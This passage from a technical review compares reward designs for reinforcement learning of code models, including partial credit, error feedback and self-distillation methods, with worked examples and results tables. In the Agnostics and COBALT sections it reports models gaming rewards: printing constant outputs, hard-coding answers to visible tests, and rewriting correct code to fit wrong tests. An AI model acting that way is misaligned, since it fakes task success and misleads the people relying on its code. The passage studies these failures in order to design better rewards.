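Li and colleagues therefore examined the direction of the updates. They took an early checkpoint from a pass-rate run and 392 tasks on which none of the 16 sampled programs was fully correct. For each task, DeepSeek-R1 supplied a correct program y*, which never entered the actual training. They then made one small GRPO update from the failed attempts and measured

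$$\Delta = \log \pi_{\text{after}}(y^*) - \log \pi_{\text{before}}(y^*)$$

A positive Δ means that the update made the correct program, y*, more probable. The values clustered near zero but rose noticeably when Li and colleagues added a reworded copy of y* to each group. Updates from one failed attempt at a time showed that some attempts made y* more probable and others made it less probable. The group's effect was so weak because these effects largely cancelled.

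Their explanation is that the pass rate is a poor measure of how close a program is to a correct one. For example, a function that averages the smallest and largest elements of a list gives the median of any evenly spaced list, such as [1,2,3,4]. If eight of the ten tests used such lists, this function would score at least 0.8, more than the original median function's 0.7. Yet it needs a complete rewrite, while the original needs only one more branch. In a group of these two programs, the update would favour the wrong method.

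In one example from the training, the task was to replace each number in a grid with the product of all the others, modulo 12,345. One attempt multiplied all the numbers into a single huge integer and then divided, and it passed 84% of the tests before timing out. Another attempt passed fewer tests but was a more useful starting point, yet the pass-rate reward was higher for the first.

To estimate how common this is, Li and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 compare the failed programs with the correct one. It labelled programs "helpful" if they were close to the correct one and a small patch could plausibly fix them, and "harmful" if they used the wrong algorithm, were too slow or relied on shortcuts. Both types occurred in 318 of the 392 tasks. In 36.5% of those 318, the best-scoring harmful program passed more tests than the best-scoring helpful one. In 57.4% of all 392, the training update made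 at least one harmful program more likely and at least one helpful program less likely.

The first figure is more robust than the second. With other prompts and with GPT-5.4 as the judge, it stayed between 28.8% and 37.4%, while the second fell to between 21.5% and 41.9%. The probe tracks only one correct program per task, so it could miss progress when an update favours a different correct program. It also does not explain why the pass-rate reward was faster at first under GRPO. The probe excluded groups that already contained a full pass, and these may account for some of that lead.

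### Correcting for the number of easy tests

Partial credit may work better if easy tests do not dominate it. *Beyond Binary* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often Qwen3-8B, before reinforcement learning, passed each test in TACO, a collection of programming problems. For 53% of the problems, the model passed more than 90% of the tests at least four times out of five.

If ρ_j is the share of attempts that pass test j, the average reward in a group is the sum of w_jρ_j over all tests. When easy tests greatly outnumber hard ones, the easy tests contribute most of this sum. A program beats the average mainly by passing a few more easy tests, and progress on the hard ones has little effect. Wang and colleagues call this cardinality bias.

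Extra weight for hard tests may not be enough to remove it. In one of their examples, a problem has 100 easy tests and 10 hard ones. Program A passes 90 easy tests and no hard ones, while program B passes 50 easy tests and 5 hard ones. With weights of 0.15 and 0.67, A still wins by 13.5 to 10.85. Their method, VeRPO, therefore also divides each weight by the approximate number of tests of similar difficulty:

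$$w_j = \frac{e^{-\alpha\rho_j}}{\hat N(\rho_j) + \delta}$$

Here α is 2, δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and N̂ is a smoothed count of the tests whose pass rates are close to ρ_j. The hundred easy tests together now count about as much as a single test, and B scores higher, 0.41 to 0.135. VeRPO adds the advantage from this partial credit to one from an ordinary binary reward, multiplied by 0.95 for each attempt the model needed.

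For the median task, suppose that ten attempts include two correct programs, seven with the even-length bug and one with a syntax error. The seven odd-length tests then have a pass rate of 0.9 and the three even-length tests a pass rate of 0.2. Without division by the standard deviation, the advantages are:

| Attempt | Pass-rate reward | VeRPO, partial credit only | VeRPO, total |
|---|---|---|---|
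| Correct | +0.31 | +0.55 | +1.31 |
| Even-length bug | +0.01 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| Syntax error | −0.69 | −0.28 | −0.47 |

The pass-rate reward leaves the buggy function almost untouched. VeRPO pushes it down, but less than the program that does not run.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 7,400 TACO problems. With one attempt per problem, VeRPO's average pass@1 over six benchmarks was 1.26 points higher than that of GRPO with a binary reward. When the model had up to four attempts and could read the test results between them, the gain was 3.12 points on average and 8.83 points on problems from Codeforces, a competition site. Their other experiments help separate the causes of the Codeforces gain.

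| Reward, with up to four attempts | Codeforces pass@1 |
|---|---|
| Binary, GRPO | 31.6 |
| Pass rate alone | 29.4 |
| VeRPO without partial credit | 34.7 |
| VeRPO with plain pass rate as partial credit | 35.8 |
| VeRPO in full | 40.4 |

About 3 of the 8.8 points remain when VeRPO gives no partial credit, so they must come from something else, perhaps the bonus for needing fewer attempts. The plain pass rate adds about 1 more point, and the corrected weights add almost 5.

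The two papers therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Wang and colleagues also found that the pass rate alone did worse than the binary reward on three of the five benchmarks compared. VeRPO keeps the binary reward throughout and recalculates the test weights from the current rollouts, whereas Li and colleagues' weighted reward used fixed difficulty labels and had no binary part. VeRPO's large gains came with several attempts per problem, which Li and colleagues did not test. With one attempt per problem, the setting closest to theirs, the gain was just over a point. Neither paper's main results table shows how much the scores vary between repeated training runs.

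### When partly correct programs hold training back

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, offer a theory of when partial credit does harm. They study a simplified policy that gives each possible output y a score, with a higher score meaning a higher probability. In the simplest case, where the outputs share no features, training changes the score at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,[r(y) - V]$$

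where π(y) is the output's current probability, r(y) its reward and V the average reward. A common output with a middling reward can therefore gain much faster than a rare output with a perfect one.

Suppose a policy writes the buggy median function 30% of the time and the correct one 1% of the time, with the other 69% spread thinly over programs that fail every test. Under the pass-rate reward, V is 0.22. The buggy function's score grows at a rate of 0.30 × 0.48 = 0.144, and the correct function's at only 0.01 × 0.78 = 0.008. Because the probabilities must add up to 1 and the buggy function's score grows much faster, the correct function at first becomes less probable. Under the binary reward, V is 0.01, so the correct function's score rises and the buggy function's score falls slightly.

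Shang and colleagues prove that the resulting delay can be arbitrarily long if the best output is rare enough at the start. Giving a mediocre output too low a reward can therefore speed up learning. The proof assumes exact gradients, which account for every possible output. In practice, only 15% of 16-rollout groups from this policy would contain a correct program, and the binary reward would produce no update from the rest.

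The result also depends on how similar the outputs are. When the mediocre and the best output share features, raising the probability of one can also raise the probability of the other, and the delay need not occur. The buggy median function shares its sorting line with the correct version, while the function that averages the smallest and largest elements shares much less with it. This fits Li and colleagues' distinction between helpful and harmful failures, although the theory does not include a way to measure similarity between real programs.

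Their experiment on partial credit had Qwen3-1.7B follow instructions rather than write code. Each answer had to satisfy two constraints, one of which might be to start with a verb. If the model already satisfied one constraint much more often than the other, a reward of 0.5 for each could lead it to learn only the easier one, while a binary reward could teach it both. If it initially satisfied the two about equally often, both rewards tended to work well. In some cases, however, partial credit taught two constraints of unequal difficulty and the binary reward failed, so the model's initial success rates alone do not determine which reward is better.

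### Rewarding code that merely runs

Partial credit can do more damage when a program can earn it without attempting the task. In *Agnostics*, Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B to write Lua, a language rare in training data. Their standard reward was binary. In two additional runs, they gave a reward of 0.2 to programs that ran without errors but produced a wrong answer.

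The average partial reward rose faster than the average full reward. In the outputs that Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues inspected, the model often announced a "draft" answer and wrote a program that ignored the problem, such as one that printed only "0". On held-out Codeforces problems, the two partial-reward runs reached a pass@1 of 13.3% and 15.6%, compared with 24.8% when training used the binary reward.

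On a second benchmark, the runs with partial credit scored 18.6% and 20.2%, against 23.0% for the binary reward. That difference is less convincing, because two other runs with the standard group size and temperature scored 19.9% and 21.6% there. All these scores were well above the untrained model's 11%, so the partial-credit runs still learned some Lua.

Printing a constant can earn more reward than an honest attempt. Suppose an honest attempt in an unfamiliar language crashes 60% of the time, gives a wrong answer 35% of the time and passes 5% of the time. Its expected reward is 0.35 × 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.12. A program that prints "0" almost never crashes, so it earns at least 0.2 nearly every time. The median function would also get only 0.2, so this reward doesn't favor it over the constant.

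By the same reasoning, the staged reward of Sijwali and Saha looks riskier, since it gives 0.6 for printing anything. CodeRL's scale also ranks any wrong answer above a crash, but half of CodeRL's training objective was imitation of reference programs, which may have kept the model from learning to print constants. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues also tried giving partial credit to programs that passed only the public tests, and the model learned to hard-code the answers to those tests.

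### Checks that do not run the code

Static analysis looks for faults in a program's text without running it, so it needs neither tests nor a sandbox. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (Ouyang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) used Pylint, which reports problems in Python code such as undefined names, unused variables and poor style. Pylint scores code out of 10, and the reward is that score divided by 10. Under Pylint's default rules, the median function loses points only because it lacks documentation comments. With those added, it would get the full reward of 1 despite its bug.

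Ouyang and colleagues compared this reward with four others, including an execution reward, which in their study is the pass rate. They trained each of four models with GRPO on 1,438 hard problems. Qwen2.5-Coder and Seed-Coder generate text from left to right. DiffuCoder and Dream-Coder are diffusion models, which fill in masked text over many steps. The table shows pass@1 in percent.

| Model | HumanEval: untrained | Static | Pass rate | LiveCodeBench: untrained | Static | Pass rate |
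|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 88.4 | 85.4 | 91.5 | 29.7 | 30.0 | 29.1 |
| Seed-Coder | 84.8 | 85.4 | 84.8 | 33.4 | 33.7 | 33.6 |
| DiffuCoder | 65.2 | 67.7 | 59.1 | 13.4 | 15.5 | 12.3 |
| Dream-Coder | 70.1 | 73.8 | 68.3 | 17.4 | 18.9 | 19.9 |

Ouyang and colleagues conclude that static checking was the better reward for three of the four models, but many of the differences are too small to support a ranking. HumanEval has 164 problems, so Seed-Coder's 0.6-point lead on it amounts to one problem. Every run used the same random seed, and each model gave one answer per problem.

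These scores can also change for reasons unrelated to correctness. In another of their results, training Qwen2.5-Coder on easy problems with a reward that checked only whether the answer contained extractable code raised its HumanEval score to 91.5%. That equals the best result with the pass-rate reward, although the check does not require the code to be valid Python.

The larger differences come from the diffusion models. On HumanEval, DiffuCoder solved 14 more problems when trained with the static-checking reward than with the pass-rate reward, and Dream-Coder solved 9 more. DiffuCoder's HumanEval score also changed sharply with other rewards. A reward for code that merely parses cut it from 65.2% to 49.4%, and adding the pass rate to a reward for extractable code cut it to 47.6%.

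Running the tests roughly doubled training time for the two left-to-right models compared with the simplest checks, while static checking added little. For the diffusion models, running the tests barely changed training time because generating the programs already took so long.

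## Letting the model read its errors while rewarding only the final result

A reward of 0.7 doesn't include the failing input or the expected output. The training system can show the model both by adding the test report to the conversation and asking for another program. The reward can then be just pass or fail.

### Repair without special training

Language models could read error messages before anyone trained them to revise code, but they gained little from it. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson et al., 2023) compared repairing a faulty program with sampling new ones. According to Gehring and colleagues' summary, independent samples were competitive with repairs, only large models gave useful feedback on errors, and further rounds of repair did not help. Gehring and colleagues found similar results in their own tests. With three attempts per problem, GPT-4o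 solved 24.3% of a set of competition problems when it could read its errors and 25.3% when it wrote three separate programs. Llama 3.1 models that had not been trained to revise code often returned the same program despite the error message.

Later models are better at repairing code. In *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation* (2025), one round of test feedback raised most models above 90% on single-request tasks that required code to be both correct and secure. However, the feedback came from the ground-truth tests, so the models read results that would not have been available to them with a hidden test suite.

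The first attempts to train on such text relied largely on imitation. LeTI (2023) fine-tuned a model on its own programs and the resulting error messages, and LeDex (2024) trained on explanations and repairs that had passed the tests. Gehring and colleagues also tried a form of imitation, fine-tuning models on the final replies in 313,639 successful conversations from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Scores on their test problems did not improve, so reinforcement learning was the remaining option.

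### RLEF step by step

RLEF, a method from Gehring and colleagues at Meta, trains a model on competitive programming problems from CodeContests. The model gets up to three attempts at each problem and, between attempts, reads reports on the public tests it failed. Each report gives the input with the expected and actual outputs, or a stack trace after a crash, and ends with "Give it another try." The whole conversation stays in the model's context.

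Most problems in the evaluation sets have only one public test. If that test for the median task used an odd-length list, the function with the even-length bug would pass and the conversation would end. The hidden tests would then produce a failing reward, with no text to explain it.

The reward for reply t is

$$r_t = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{last reply, and every test passes} \\ -1 & \text{last reply, and any test fails} \\ -0.2 & \text{the reply contains no valid code} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

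Gehring and colleagues added the −0.2 penalty because, in early experiments, the model could start writing invalid code in replies before the final one. Another term penalises drift from the original model.

For the baseline, PPO's additional model reads the conversation so far, c_t, and predicts the total reward still to come, V(c_t). Leaving out the drift penalty, the advantage of reply t is

$$A_t = \sum_{i \ge t} r_i - V(c_t)$$

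and every token in the reply gets the same advantage. Suppose the model has a 20% chance of writing a correct median function at once and, after a failure, a 50% chance of repairing it. The overall chance of success is 60%, so a well-trained V predicts 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 at the start and 0 after the failure. If the model writes the buggy function and then repairs it, the advantages are +0.8 for the buggy program and +1.0 for the repair.

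### Results with three attempts

The table compares two ways for the model to write three programs per problem. In the "separate" columns, the model writes them independently and the system submits one. In the "feedback" columns, the model reads its errors from each program before writing the next. All figures are percentages of problems solved. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ are sets of easier problems not used in training.

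| Model | CodeContests: separate | Feedback | HumanEval+: separate | Feedback | MBPP+: separate | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, before | 11.8 | 10.5 | 65.3 | 63.9 | 58.3 | 60.5 |
| 8B, after | 9.7 | 16.0 | 67.5 | 69.5 | 57.0 | 63.1 |
| 70B, before | 26.2 | 27.5 | 73.2 | 75.0 | 66.9 | 70.2 |
| 70B, after | 30.3 | 40.1 | 78.6 | 80.4 | 67.6 | 72.2 |

On CodeContests, the 70B model's score rose from 27.5% to 40.1% with feedback, though the paper's body text gives 38.0% for the trained model. The previous best system, which used GPT-4 in a hand-built workflow, reached 29% with five submissions chosen from 100 samples.

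The gains on the other two benchmarks are smaller, and not all of them come from reading errors. On HumanEval+, the 70B model gained 5.4 points both with and without feedback, so it may have improved at writing code rather than at using feedback. The 8B model's gains depend more on feedback. On MBPP+, for example, it gained 2.6 points with feedback and lost 1.3 without it.

### Whether the model uses what it reads

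A second and third attempt could raise the score even if the model ignored the error messages, because it would have more chances to guess. To rule this out, Gehring and colleagues gave the trained models feedback from unrelated problems. They ran a wrong solution to a different problem on that problem's public tests and showed the model the resulting errors. The conversation still ended when the model's own program passed the real public tests, so only the content of the error messages was false.

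With false feedback, the models repaired far fewer errors. Pass@1 fell, and it fell further when more attempts were allowed. Pass@10 fell only slightly, because the models still tried varied solutions and often found a correct one within ten conversations, though not reliably in a single one. The trained models therefore use the content of the feedback, although greater variety also accounts for part of their improvement. False feedback can mislead the models as well as fail to help them, so the drop in pass@1 may overstate how much true feedback adds.

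Another experiment removed the error text during training, so the 8B model saw only the request to try again. It reached 10.9%, the same as with training on single attempts, compared with 16.0% for the full method. This experiment does not quite isolate the effect of the error text either, because the model without feedback always had to write three programs and could break a correct one.

Longer reports had mixed effects. When Gehring and colleagues let the trained models read up to eight failures from a pool of 20 tests that included hidden ones, the 70B model rose from 38.0% to 41.2% on the test problems. The 8B model fell from 16.0% to 14.4%, though it gained about one percentage point on a separate validation set.

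### Why the first attempt need not improve

In the worked example, the buggy first program had an advantage of +0.8. A correct first program would have had the same advantage, since either conversation ends with a reward of 1. PPO can still favour correct first programs on average, because the model fails to repair some buggy ones. If it repairs them with probability q, the average reward after a buggy first program is 2q − 1, which is 2(1 − q) less than after a correct one. This difference is 1 at q = 0.5 but only 0.2 at q = 0.9, so the incentive to write a correct program on the first try shrinks as the model gets better at repair.

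The 8B model's separate attempts on CodeContests fell from 11.8% to 9.7%, a drop of three or four of the 165 test problems, which looks like an example of this. On the 117 validation problems, however, its separate attempts rose from 9.4% to 16.2%, almost as high as its 17.2% with feedback. The 70B model's results are more consistent. Its attempts with feedback gained about 12 points on both sets, while its separate attempts gained 4 points on the test problems and almost nothing on the validation problems. RLEF clearly taught the larger model to revise, but its effect on first attempts is uncertain.

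Training on single attempts may leave models poor at correcting their mistakes. *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that such training produces "effective solvers but poor revisers", which tend to repeat their first answer when told to try again. That work concerns reasoning questions, and Gehring and colleagues' results on code are more encouraging. Their 70B model, trained on single attempts, rose from 27.5% to 32.9% when it could read feedback, though this was still well short of RLEF.

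### Giving credit to failures that lead to a repair

In RLEF, each conversation is a single sequence of attempts. *MURPHY* (Ekbote, Lingam and colleagues, 2025) branches at every failure and replaces PPO with GRPO. The model writes eight programs for a problem. Each program that fails a test goes back into the prompt with its error report, and the model writes eight revisions of it, for a total of up to 72 programs. The reward is the pass rate, and GRPO compares each program only with others from the same prompt.

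Before that comparison, MURPHY passes rewards back from revisions to the failed programs they came from. In the main version, a failed program gets the highest reward among its own and those of its revisions. In the alternative, it gets the average of its own reward and the mean reward of its revisions. Suppose the median function scores 0.7, and two of its eight revisions are correct while six still score 0.7. Its reward becomes 1 under the first rule and about 0.74 under the second. The first rule gives a program that the model can repair the same reward as a correct one, as RLEF does after a successful repair.

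In practice, taking the maximum did not have the expected drawback. With OLMo-2-7B, it produced better first attempts on HumanEval than averaging did (45.5% against 37.4%), and better third attempts. With Qwen3-1.7B, the two rules gave similar scores. Ekbote and colleagues suggest that averaging weakens the training signal when only a few revisions succeed.

The next table compares MURPHY with ordinary GRPO when both generate up to 72 programs per training problem. The models had either one attempt or up to three with feedback from visible tests, and their scores came from hidden tests.

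| Model and training | HumanEval: one | Three | MBPP: one | Three | BigCodeBench-Hard: one | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, GRPO | 77.4 | 82.1 | 45.9 | 57.2 | 10.6 | 20.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MURPHY | 79.7 | 86.6 | 44.7 | 62.0 | 7.0 | 20.3 |
| OLMo-2-7B, GRPO | 41.3 | 43.7 | 32.9 | 35.8 | 0.7 | 2.7 |
| OLMo-2-7B, MURPHY | 45.5 | 52.2 | 29.3 | 39.7 | 1.8 | 3.4 |

MURPHY is ahead in five of the six comparisons with three attempts, but with one attempt it leads in three and trails in three. The biggest lead, 8.5 points for OLMo on HumanEval, partly reflects a weak baseline, since GRPO with only eight programs per problem reached 48.2% there.

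The revised version of *MURPHY* (2025) adds comparisons with other methods that train on several attempts, including one that gives every program in a conversation the conversation's final reward. MURPHY beat the best of these methods by up to 6.2 points with three attempts, and by 4.2 points on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench with five attempts. Its first-attempt scores were close to those of the best competing method.

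### Putting the weight back on the first attempt

If users will mostly see the first program, the reward can say so. Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MusaCoder*, trained models to write GPU kernels, the low-level programs that run on graphics chips. The work comes from Moore Threads, which makes such chips. They argue that rewarding the last or best attempt encourages weak first programs that depend on later repair. Their reward for a conversation is

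$$R = \alpha s_1 + (1-\alpha)\max_k s_k + b$$

where s_k is the score of attempt k, α is 0.75, and b is a bonus for success in the first or second attempt. A program that passes only a share q of its tests scores −0.5 + 0.5q, and a correct one scores at least 1. By this formula, the median function would score −0.15. If the model repaired it on the second attempt, the conversation would earn 0.75 × (−0.15) + 0.25 × 1 = 0.14 before the bonus, whereas a correct first program would earn 1. Training also updates the model only on the tokens of its first program. The later attempts just help to score it.

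On KernelBench, a benchmark of GPU kernels, the 27-billion-parameter model got 88.6% of its single attempts right. Without the anchored reward, the figure was 83.5%. The bonus may account for part of the difference. (Wang and colleagues' VeRPO, with its factor of 0.95 for each attempt needed, applies a milder version of the same pressure.)

Cheng and colleagues also use error reports when all eight programs in a group fail and GRPO has nothing to compare. They store one failed program with its error report and later present the pair as a repair task. Here the model does learn from the repair itself. Removing this step cut the score to 83.2%, a slightly larger loss than removing the anchored reward. They use repair tasks sparingly and mainly late in training, because too many could make the model dependent on feedback.

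### Training on one revision at a time

Another solution is to treat each revision as a separate task with its own reward. *RefineRL* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a training set built from 4,500 competition problems and about 4,200 revision prompts. Some prompts contain the model's earlier program and a test it failed. Others contain only the program and an instruction to look for mistakes, since a program can pass the public tests and still be wrong. A later repair doesn't raise the reward for a poor first program, because the two are never part of the same rollout.

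First attempts improved along with revision. Qwen3-4B-2507's single-attempt score rose from 62.7% to 70.4% on LiveCodeBench v5 and from 55.2% to 61.6% on v6. Training with the same reward on the original problems alone raised the scores to 67.0% and 58.0%. Practice at revision can therefore help a model write better first programs, although the revision prompts also nearly doubled the training set. The model's answers during revision also grew from about 10,300 tokens to 17,600, so some of the improvement may come from more reasoning per attempt.

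RefineRL's reward depends on the order of the tests:

$$R = \left(\frac{k}{n}\right)^2$$

where n is the number of tests and k the number that the program passes before its first failure. If the three even-length tests come last out of ten, the median function earns 0.49. If one of them comes third, it earns 0.04. Fu and colleagues compared this formula with a linear reward and a pass-or-fail reward on the same training data. The last two columns below allow up to 16 queries, with revision continuing for a while even after the public tests pass.

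| Reward | v5, one attempt | v6, one attempt | v5, revision | v6, revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 62.7 | 55.2 | 71.3 | 62.1 |
| Pass or fail | 64.2 | 55.4 | 70.6 | 61.4 |
| Linear | 68.2 | 59.9 | 74.0 | 65.1 |
| Squared | 70.4 | 61.6 | 76.0 | 67.8 |

The pass-or-fail reward barely changed anything here, which is hard to reconcile with Li and colleagues' finding that partial credit brought no lasting benefit. This may be because RefineRL stops counting at the first failure. A program that uses the wrong method but passes 80% of its tests, with failures scattered among them, would receive little under the squared formula but 0.8 under the ordinary pass rate. Training length may matter too, since Li and colleagues also saw an early lead for partial credit under GRPO, which then disappeared.

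### Learning to trust a wrong report

*COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also trains on single revisions, but takes them from stored conversations. A reference model first produces conversations of up to three attempts, and the system keeps those that contain at least one correct program. It cuts these conversations at each attempt, and the model being trained writes only the next program. The reward is the fraction of hidden tests that this program passes. This avoids generating whole conversations again after every update. The method assumes that a model can usually write a correct program next, however bad the previous one was.

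After eight revisions, two 8-billion-parameter models trained this way scored 31.7% and 38.5% on LiveCodeBench, up from 22.7% and 32.3%. They kept improving beyond the three attempts used in training. Ordinary single-attempt training brought the same models to 27.7% and 34.7%.

The same training made the models more likely to follow feedback that was wrong. The COBALT experiments swapped the expected outputs of two public tests, so that no correct program could pass them. A trained Qwen3-8B solved 47.0% of the problems at first but 41.4% after eight revisions, because it changed correct programs to fit the incorrect tests. GPT-5, acting as judge, found 855 harmful revisions of this kind by the trained model and 229 by the untrained model. In about half of the 855, the trained model had hard-coded an answer.

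Adding false reports to the training data reduced the count to 85, and the model's score then rose from 47.7% to 50.5% over the eight revisions. This model relied less on the reports, and it did slightly worse on LiveCodeBench, where they were accurate.

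## Turning execution output into a training target

RLEF, COBALT and similar methods show the model an error report but still derive the weight update from a reward. Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which Hübotter and colleagues published in January 2026, derives the update from the report itself.

### One training step

SDPO repeats four steps.

1. The model writes several attempts at a problem (eight in the coding experiments), and the verifier runs the tests.
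2. For each attempt, the training program writes a second prompt. It repeats the problem, adds the error output or a correct attempt from the same group (a sibling), and ends with the instruction "Correctly solve the original question."
3. The model, now acting as the teacher, re-scores the original attempt under the second prompt. At every position, it computes the probability of each possible next token, given the part of the attempt before that position.
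4. The update moves the model's unaided probabilities towards the teacher's.

In the second step, an attempt that passed serves as its own correct solution, so the teacher tends to support it. The third step takes much less compute than writing another program because it generates no new text.

For an attempt y at problem x with feedback f, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_t \text{KL}\big(p_t \,\|\, \text{stopgrad}[q_t]\big), \qquad p_t(v) = \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad q_t(v) = \pi_\theta(v \mid x, f, y_{<t})$$

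where p_t(v) is the unaided policy's probability for a next token v, q_t(v) is the teacher's, and y with the subscript <t stands for the tokens before position t. The KL term is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they move apart. "Stopgrad" holds the teacher's probabilities fixed during the update. Without it, training could reduce the loss by making the model ignore the feedback.

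The gradient of this loss has the form of a policy gradient, so a team that already runs GRPO mainly has to swap the advantages:

$$A^{\text{GRPO}}_{i} = r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G) \qquad A^{\text{SDPO}}_{i,t}(v) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, f_i, y_{i,<t})}{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{i,<t})}$$

GRPO assigns one number to attempt i, while SDPO assigns one to each candidate token v at each position t, including tokens the model did not write. To save memory, the coding runs tracked only the 20 most probable candidates at each position and treated all the others as one. SDPO can also learn when every attempt in a group fails, because each attempt still has its error output.

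The position after the sorting line in the median function shows the difference. This example reuses the invented probabilities from earlier and treats all remaining tokens as one.

| Next token | Policy | Teacher, given the failing case | Advantage | Push on the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `return` | 0.60 | 0.15 | −1.39 | −0.46 |
| `if` | 0.10 | 0.50 | +1.61 | +0.22 |
| All others | 0.30 | 0.35 | +0.15 | +0.23 |

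The last column shows how much a small update raises or lowers each token's score, the number the model converts into a probability. It equals π(v)[A(v) − Ā], where Ā is the policy's average advantage at that position, here −0.62. The update moves probability away from `return`, as it should. The other tokens together gain as much as `if`, although the teacher hardly favours them, because the change in a token's score is also proportional to its current probability.

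If one of four attempts had passed, GRPO without division by the standard deviation would give every token in the buggy function, including `return`, an advantage of −0.25. It would not assign an advantage to the missing `if`.

Because the teacher and the policy share their weights, an error in one can reinforce the same error in the other. Hübotter and colleagues therefore move the teacher's weights only 1% of the way toward the policy's at each update. On their coding benchmark, the best score with this teacher was 49.3%. A teacher frozen at the start did almost as well, at 48.8%, but with a teacher that copied the policy immediately, the best score was 36.1% and training eventually diverged.

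### Results on LiveCodeBench

The main coding experiment trained Qwen3-8B on the 131 problems that LiveCodeBench v6 added between February and May 2025. After 80 steps, SDPO reached 48.8% and GRPO 41.2%, averaged over three runs each. SDPO matched GRPO's final score using a quarter as many generations.

Training and evaluation used the same 131 problems. Training used a random half of each problem's tests and the final score used all of them, which gives some protection against programs that fit only the training tests. With the listed settings of 32 problems per step and eight attempts per problem, the model would have attempted each problem about 156 times by the end of training. The experiment therefore measures how fast a model learns a fixed set of problems and doesn't test transfer to unseen ones.

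The comparison with GRPO is still fair because both methods used the same amount of training on the same problems. The paper's comparison with Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 40.5% on the public leaderboard, is unfair because that model did not get the 80 steps of training on those problems.

| Training | LiveCodeBench v6 | Average on other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9 | 43.5 |
| GRPO | 41.2 | 41.8 |
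| Fine-tuning on the teacher's correct programs | 42.7 | 41.4 |
| SDPO | 48.8 | 42.4 |

The last column covers instruction following, creative writing and general knowledge, and shows how much the model forgot. The model forgot slightly less with SDPO than with the other methods. The fine-tuning baseline uses the same teacher and feedback as SDPO, but it has the teacher write new programs and trains the model to copy the correct ones, which takes twice as many generations. It scored 6 points lower than SDPO, so much of SDPO's gain seems to come from correcting the model's own attempts.

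### Error output and correct siblings

Hübotter and colleagues separately tested several kinds of information that the teacher's prompt can contain. The table shows the teacher's accuracy when it writes its own programs before training, and the policy's accuracy after up to 60 training steps.

| Added to the teacher's prompt | Teacher before training | Policy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Error output | 32.5 | 39.9 |
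| Correct sibling | 42.4 | 42.6 |
| Both | 42.5 | 48.3 |
| Both, plus the failed attempt | 39.3 | 44.5 |

Error output alone brought the policy to 39.9%, slightly below GRPO's 41.2%, though GRPO had 20 more steps. SDPO's clear lead over GRPO on code therefore depends on combining error output with correct siblings. The standard prompt, as described, includes error output only when the group has no correct attempt. If the ablation followed that rule, the "both" condition used error output only for problems without a correct sibling.

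Adding the failed attempt to the prompt made the results worse. The teacher tended to repeat the attempt, and its programs produced the same test output as the failed attempt 30% of the time, compared with 10% when the prompt left it out. The policy also became less varied.

With both kinds of feedback, the policy reached 48.3%, above its teacher's initial 42.5%. A policy fine-tuned on a fixed set of the initial teacher's answers would not normally surpass that teacher.

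Hübotter and colleagues also found that both the information in the feedback and the finer credit assignment contributed to SDPO's advantage over GRPO. SDPO still beat GRPO when they averaged its advantages within each attempt into one number, which made its credit assignment as coarse as GRPO's. Giving separate credit at each position, but only for the most probable token, did better, and giving it for 100 candidate tokens did best.

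### Small models make poor teachers

SDPO relies on the model to identify the wrong tokens from a report, and small models are bad at this. Within the Qwen3 family, SDPO's lead over GRPO was slight for the smallest models and grew with model size. With the older Qwen2.5-1.5B, SDPO did worse than GRPO.

A weighted average of the GRPO and SDPO advantages, with 90% of the weight on GRPO's, clearly outperformed SDPO alone for the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 but did slightly worse for the 8-billion-parameter model. A pass-fail reward seems to be a useful check on a weak teacher but to add little to a stronger one.

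### Searching for one hard solution

SDPO can also keep training a model on a single problem until the model solves it. The model makes 16 attempts, SDPO updates its weights using the feedback, and the model tries again. GRPO with a binary reward cannot learn anything from the problem until an attempt succeeds.

Hübotter and colleagues compared this search with independent sampling and with one long conversation in which the model reads its past errors. They used 19 hard problems from LiveCodeBench. Nine were classed as very hard because 64 samples from the untrained model had less than a 3% chance of containing a correct program. They kept only problems that at least one of the three methods solved.

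| Measure | SDPO | Independent samples | Long conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard: solved within 2,750 attempts | 53.2% | 41.5% | 35.6% |
| Very hard: mean attempts to first success | 1,739 | 2,180 | 2,121 |
| All 19: solved within 2,750 attempts | 78% | 72.3% | 68.4% |
| All 19: mean attempts to first success | 894 | 1,145 | 1,141 |

The paper's headline result, that SDPO needs about a third as many attempts on the very hard problems, applies only at the point where each method has a 22% chance of having found a solution. The average number of attempts, with an unsuccessful search counted as 2,750, falls by only about a fifth. SDPO was slower than independent sampling on four of the nine problems.

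A few more lucky samples in the baseline would also have changed the comparison considerably. The baseline comes from 2,944 samples per problem, and the reported averages match exactly one success on each of four problems and none on the other five.

On 15 of the 19 problems, the initial teacher never wrote a correct program after reading a single report, but SDPO eventually solved them. SDPO first solved one of these problems after 321 attempts, and neither of the other two methods solved it at all. Feedback can apparently improve a program in small steps even when no single report is enough to fix it.

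### Why a better teacher may not help

Agrawal and colleagues showed with their three-answer example that a step towards a better teacher can lower the average reward. They also prove a general formula for when this happens. For a small, idealised step of size η,

$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}) \approx J(\pi) - \eta\,\text{Cov}_{y \sim \pi}\left(r(y),\; \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_T(y)}\right)$$

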